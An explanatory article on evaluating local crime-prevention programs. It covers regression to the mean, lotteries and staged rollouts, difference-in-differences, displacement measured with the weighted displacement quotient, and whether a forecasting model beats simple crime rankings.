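A city that treats its most dangerous blocks will usually see crime fall there, even if the treatment does nothing. A block's crime count in a bad year is partly due to chance, so it tends to be lower the next year. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a city has 1,000 blocks, each with a long-run average of five crimes a year. By chance, last year's worst 100 blocks averaged about 9.2 crimes each. If the city puts new lamps on those blocks and the lamps have no effect, crime there will still fall to about five per block this year, a 46 percent drop that could be mistaken for an effect of the lamps. Real blocks differ in their long-run rates, so a chronic hot spot won't fall all the way to the city's average, but it will usually fall somewhat.

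### Crime that would have fallen anyway

New York's police department reported that shootings fell by 62.5 percent in the first four months of 2026 in the small zones where it had concentrated foot patrols. Vital City tested how much of such a drop could come from the choice of zones. It picked the blocks with the most shootings in one year and tracked shootings there the next summer. From 2015 to 2023, a period almost entirely without a zone program, shootings on the chosen blocks fell by an average of 76 percent, while shootings across the city rose by an average of 6 percent. In the summer of 2020, shootings rose by 150 percent across the city but fell by 47 percent on the blocks with the most shootings in 2019.

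The simulation probably exaggerates the problem because it picked single blocks, while a police zone covers about 24, and random variation evens out more over a larger area. The zones may well have prevented some shootings. Independent researchers compared the zones of the earlier Operation Impact with similar blocks nearby and found that crime had fallen by 10 to 14 percent, while the department had typically claimed 20 to 44 percent. In October 2026 the police commissioner was still crediting the strategy of putting officers where "the data tells us they are needed most," according to Police1's *NYPD data shows record-low numbers of shooting victims* (2026).

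Choosing blocks from a longer record reduces the error. In the invented city, the worst 100 blocks over three years would average about 7.4 crimes a year, so the false drop would be 32 percent instead of 46. It is better to choose the blocks from one year's records and use a later year as the baseline. If the city picks its blocks from 2024 and installs the lamps at the start of 2026, it would compare 2026 with 2025, because most of the bad luck of 2024 would have passed by 2025.

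Townsley and Pease found in *Hot Spots and Cold Comfort* that crime in a hot spot can start falling before police name it as one. They studied 42 hot spots that a British police division named in 2000. Crime there had peaked six weeks earlier, and naming the hot spots did not speed up the fall. Local officers may already have been dealing with the problem, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

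A general fall in crime makes programs look better too. Lopez and Boxerman (2026), in *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*, found that the homicide rate in 30 large cities was 51 percent lower in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2022. A program that started in 2022 could appear to have halved homicides even if it had no effect. Robbery fell by 17 percent in one year. If robberies on a block fell from 20 to 16 over that year, the general trend would account for about 3.4 of the 4 fewer robberies.

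A city can't correct for this by subtracting the national trend, because trends differ by city and by type of crime. Homicides fell in 21 of the 30 cities from 2025 to 2026 but rose by 64 percent in Norfolk, Virginia. In the first quarter of 2026, they fell by 27 percent in New York and 44 percent in Washington, according to Pew's *Why Are Homicides Declining Across the United States* (2026). Reports of domestic violence, meanwhile, rose by 8 percent.

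An analyst also cannot subtract the effect of each cause of the decline, because nobody is sure what the causes are. *What's Driving the Homicide Decline?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that four dozen researchers assessed nearly 50 possible causes in September 2026. The easing of disruption from the pandemic was the only one that a majority considered a major contributor. The city therefore needs similar places that did not get the treatment to estimate what would have happened without it.

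### Designs for a fair comparison

#### A lottery among flagged blocks

Suppose 100 blocks qualify for lamps and the city can afford to light 50. If it picks the 50 at random, chance will have raised earlier crime by about the same amount in both groups, and both will follow the same citywide trend. The difference in crime between the groups afterward is a fair estimate of the lamps' effect.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that random assignment needs a fairly large number of hot spots and may not suit a program with only a few. Suppose untreated blocks average ten crimes a year and lamps prevent a fifth of them. Then 50 untreated blocks would have about 500 crimes, and 50 blocks with lamps would have about 400. If crimes occur independently, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that wide. With ten blocks in each group, the totals would be about 100 and 80, and chance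 alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven.

Those calculations are optimistic because crimes often cluster. Marchant argues in *A reply to Profs Farrington and Welsh* that the variance of crime counts is about ten times what it would be if crimes were independent, and that a well-known review of street lighting did not properly account for this or for regression to the mean. If the variance is that high, even the gap between 500 and 400 could easily be chance. Pairing blocks with similar histories before the draw recovers some of the lost precision.

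The comparison also assumes that lamps on one street don't affect crime on untreated streets. Suppose two streets would each have ten thefts without new lamps, and installing lamps on one moves two of its thefts to the other. The counts are then eight and twelve, so the lamps appear to have prevented four thefts when they prevented none. To guard against this in Bogotá, Blattman and colleagues grouped the untreated streets by whether they were within 250 meters of a treated street, 250 to 500 meters away, or farther. They could then check whether crime had changed on the nearer streets and use unaffected streets for the main comparison.

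#### A rollout in stages

A city that intends to light every flagged street can still learn something from the order of the work. The table shows recorded crimes on three invented batches of streets in a city where crime is falling by 10 percent a year:

| Streets | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A, lit at the start of year 1 | 100 | 72 | 65 |
| Batch B, lit at the start of year 2 | 100 | 90 | 65 |
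| Batch C, still waiting | 100 | 90 | 81 |

In year 1, crime fell by 28 in Batch A and by 10 in the batches still waiting for new lamps. Subtracting the second change from the first, a method known as difference-in-differences, gives 18 crimes prevented. A before-and-after comparison of Batch A alone would have given 28. In year 2, crime fell by 25 in Batch B and by 9 in Batch C, so the new lamps prevented 16. Both results are about a fifth of the crimes the streets would otherwise have had.

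Batch A is a poor comparison for Batch B in year 2 because Batch A already has lamps. If the effect of those lamps were wearing off, crime in Batch A would be rising again, and the lamps in Batch B would look more effective than they are.

This method assumes that crime would have followed the same trend in every batch without the lamps. An analyst can check whether the trends matched in the years before the work, though that doesn't guarantee they would have kept matching. If the batches start with very different amounts of crime, comparing percentage changes is usually safer than comparing changes in the number of crimes. The assumption fails if crews start with the streets that just had their worst year, which is a possible weakness of Philadelphia's lighting rollout. Choosing the order of the batches at random would prevent this without delaying the work.

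#### Matched places

If the city has already treated the streets it considered worst, an analyst can compare them to untreated streets with similar crime, land use and foot traffic. As in the five-city test of risk terrain modeling, matching can't account for anything nobody recorded, such as a feud.

Matching streets on one year of crime can reintroduce regression to the mean. Suppose a treated street usually has ten crimes a year, and the analyst matches it with a street that usually has five but had ten last year. The second street then returns to five. If the treatment prevents two crimes on the first street, that street still has eight, so the treatment appears to have increased crime. Matching on several years makes this mistake less likely.

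### Finding out where the crime went

To check for displacement, an analyst counts crimes in three places: the treated area, a buffer zone where crime might have moved, and a comparison area that the program could not have affected. The buffer usually surrounds the treated area, but drug sellers who leave one park may go to another several blocks away. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, a buffer that is too large can hide displacement. Ten extra robberies stand out in a zone that normally has 30, but not in one that has 1,000. The analyst should also check other hours and types of crime within the treated area.

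Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced a way to summarize these counts, the weighted displacement quotient, in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003):

$$\text{WDQ}=\frac{D_1/C_1-D_0/C_0}{R_1/C_1-R_0/C_0}$$

Here $R$ is the number of crimes in the treated area, $D$ the number in the buffer and $C$ the number in the comparison area, with 0 for before the program and 1 for after. The bottom of the fraction measures how the treated area changed relative to the comparison area, and the top does the same for the buffer. The quotient makes sense only if crime fell in the treated area, because otherwise the program displaced nothing. A positive result means that the buffer improved too. A result between 0 and −1 means that some crime seems to have moved, but less than the program prevented. A result below −1 means that the increase in the buffer outweighs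 the reduction in the treated area.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* applies the formula to a neighborhood in Lancashire, England, where police and their partners combined enforcement with youth outreach, lighting and fencing. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the neighborhood and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area:

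$$\text{WDQ}=\frac{157/318-178/308}{110/318-207/308}=\frac{-0.084}{-0.326}\approx0.26$$

The guide's figure of 0.411 is an arithmetic error. Given the trend in the comparison area, the neighborhood had about 104 fewer crimes than expected and the buffer about 27 fewer, for a total of 131. If crimes in the buffer had risen to 230, the quotient would be about −0.45, meaning that displaced crime would have offset nearly half of the neighborhood's reduction.

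The quotient is reported without a margin of error. If the crimes were independent, the improvement in the neighborhood is far too large to be due to chance, but a change as large as the one in the buffer would occur by chance about one time in four. The Lancashire figures are therefore weak evidence that the benefits spread. Somewhat broader evidence comes from the New Deal for Communities, an English regeneration program. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* concludes that fears of displacement around such programs look unfounded and that a spread of benefits is much more likely.

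Displacement is especially hard to detect in small studies, because the crimes spread out as they move. Santiago Tobón, one of the Bogotá researchers, gave Méndez Beck an example in which each treated hot spot loses all ten of its crimes, and those crimes spread evenly over 20 neighboring streets, so each street gains only half a crime. In a study of five treated hot spots, the fall from 50 crimes to none would be obvious. If the 100 neighboring streets normally had five crimes each, their total would rise from 500 to 550, which could easily be chance. The researchers might report a complete success with no significant displacement, even though the city had as much crime as before. A city expanding a program to hundreds of streets should therefore add up the estimated changes on all the nearby streets and report the uncertainty in that total.

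### What to count besides recorded crime

The main outcome should be the specific problem the city tried to solve. On the invented block, that means robberies beside the lot between nine and midnight, which a total of all police reports could hide. But recorded crime misses many of the effects that residents care about:

| Outcome | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Victim survey | Crimes that nobody reported | People who have moved away may not answer |
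| Injuries treated at hospitals | Violence the police never heard about | Some injured people don't seek treatment |
| Use of outdoor space | Whether people walk or sit outside in the evening | Weather and seasons change it too |
| Stops and arrests | Whether a repair program has led to more enforcement | Officers may not record every stop |
| Rents | Whether tenants end up paying for the improvement | Rents may be rising across the city |
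| Who moved away | Whether the original residents got the benefit | People also move for unrelated reasons |

Rent increases and moves can affect how the other measures should be interpreted. Suppose rents rise after the repairs, and tenants who had often been robbed leave for cheaper streets. A survey of whoever lives on the block a year later might find fewer victims and happier residents, even if the people the city meant to help are no safer. Researchers should try to interview the original residents wherever they now live, and compare moves and rent increases with those on untreated blocks.

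Repairs can make residents more willing to call the police, so an analyst also needs to know whether the share of crimes reported has changed. In Bogotá, Blattman and colleagues surveyed about 24,000 people and found no sign that the program affected whether people reported crimes, which made the police data easier to trust.

A neighborhood program will rarely have a survey that large. If one resident in ten was a victim last year, a survey of 1,000 people will include only about 100 victims. With so few, a rise in their reporting rate from 40 to 50 percent could be due to chance. Crimes that people nearly always report are a useful check. If reports of minor assaults rise while hospital visits for assault injuries fall, the cause is more likely to be better reporting than more violence.

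### Testing the forecast separately from the lamps

If crime falls on blocks that a model chose, the lamps may deserve all the credit. A spreadsheet of past crimes might have sent them to equally good places. To find out, the city could ask three sources for 100 blocks each: the model, a ranking by past counts, and residents. It would then install the same lamps on a random half of each list. Invented results might look like this:

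| Who chose the blocks | Crimes per unlit block | Crimes per lit block | Crimes prevented per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Past counts | 11 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| Residents | 7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

The model found the blocks with the most crime, but the lamps prevented the most crime on the blocks that residents chose, perhaps because residents picked streets where darkness was the problem. A test of forecasting accuracy would have ranked the residents' choices last. Lamps on the model's blocks prevented only 0.1 more crimes per block each year than lamps on the spreadsheet's blocks. The city could compare that difference, ten crimes a year on 100 blocks, with the price of the software.

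A real trial of this size could not measure such small differences reliably, so several cities would need to pool their results. The model's list of blocks will also overlap with the spreadsheet's. If the two lists share 80 of 100 blocks, only the other 20 provide evidence about which list is better.

A cheaper first step is to ask officers, repair crews and residents to list the blocks where they expect crime before they see the forecast. Townsley and Pease suggest a similar test of how well officers already know their hot spots. If the people who work on the street can name most of the blocks the model picks, the city has little reason to pay for the model.

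### Records to keep and reasons to stop

Some of the most important records cannot be recovered later. Before work starts, the city should save the full list of eligible blocks, including those it did not treat, along with each block's score and the reason for every exception. Otherwise nobody can reconstruct a fair comparison. During the program, the city should record when each lamp began working, when it failed, what the work cost, and which patrols or other programs reached the same block. Without these records, a city can end up with no result, as Chicago did in the five-city test.

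The city should also save a dated copy of the crime data. Hall (2026) warns in *Reality Check* that New York's counts change after their release, and that crime may be worse than first announced. Comparing last year's settled figures with this month's early ones could make crime appear to fall when it has not. The analyst should give the figures for both periods the same length of time to settle.

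Before it sees any results, the city should decide what would lead it to end the program. Suppose a lighting program must prevent five robberies a year to be worth its cost. If the plausible range runs from two extra robberies a year to three prevented, the city should spend the money on something else. If the range runs from two extra to 12 prevented, the program may still be worthwhile, so the city needs more data. A small study with no clear effect is a weak reason to cancel a program, especially if the city installed only half of the lamps.

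The city should pause the program early if police stops rise on the repair blocks without a separate reason, if tenants leave faster than on similar untreated blocks, or if crime in the buffer zone rises by more than it falls on the treated streets. It should also consider dropping only the part that failed. If the model is no better than a spreadsheet at identifying which blocks to treat, the city can cancel the software and keep installing lamps.
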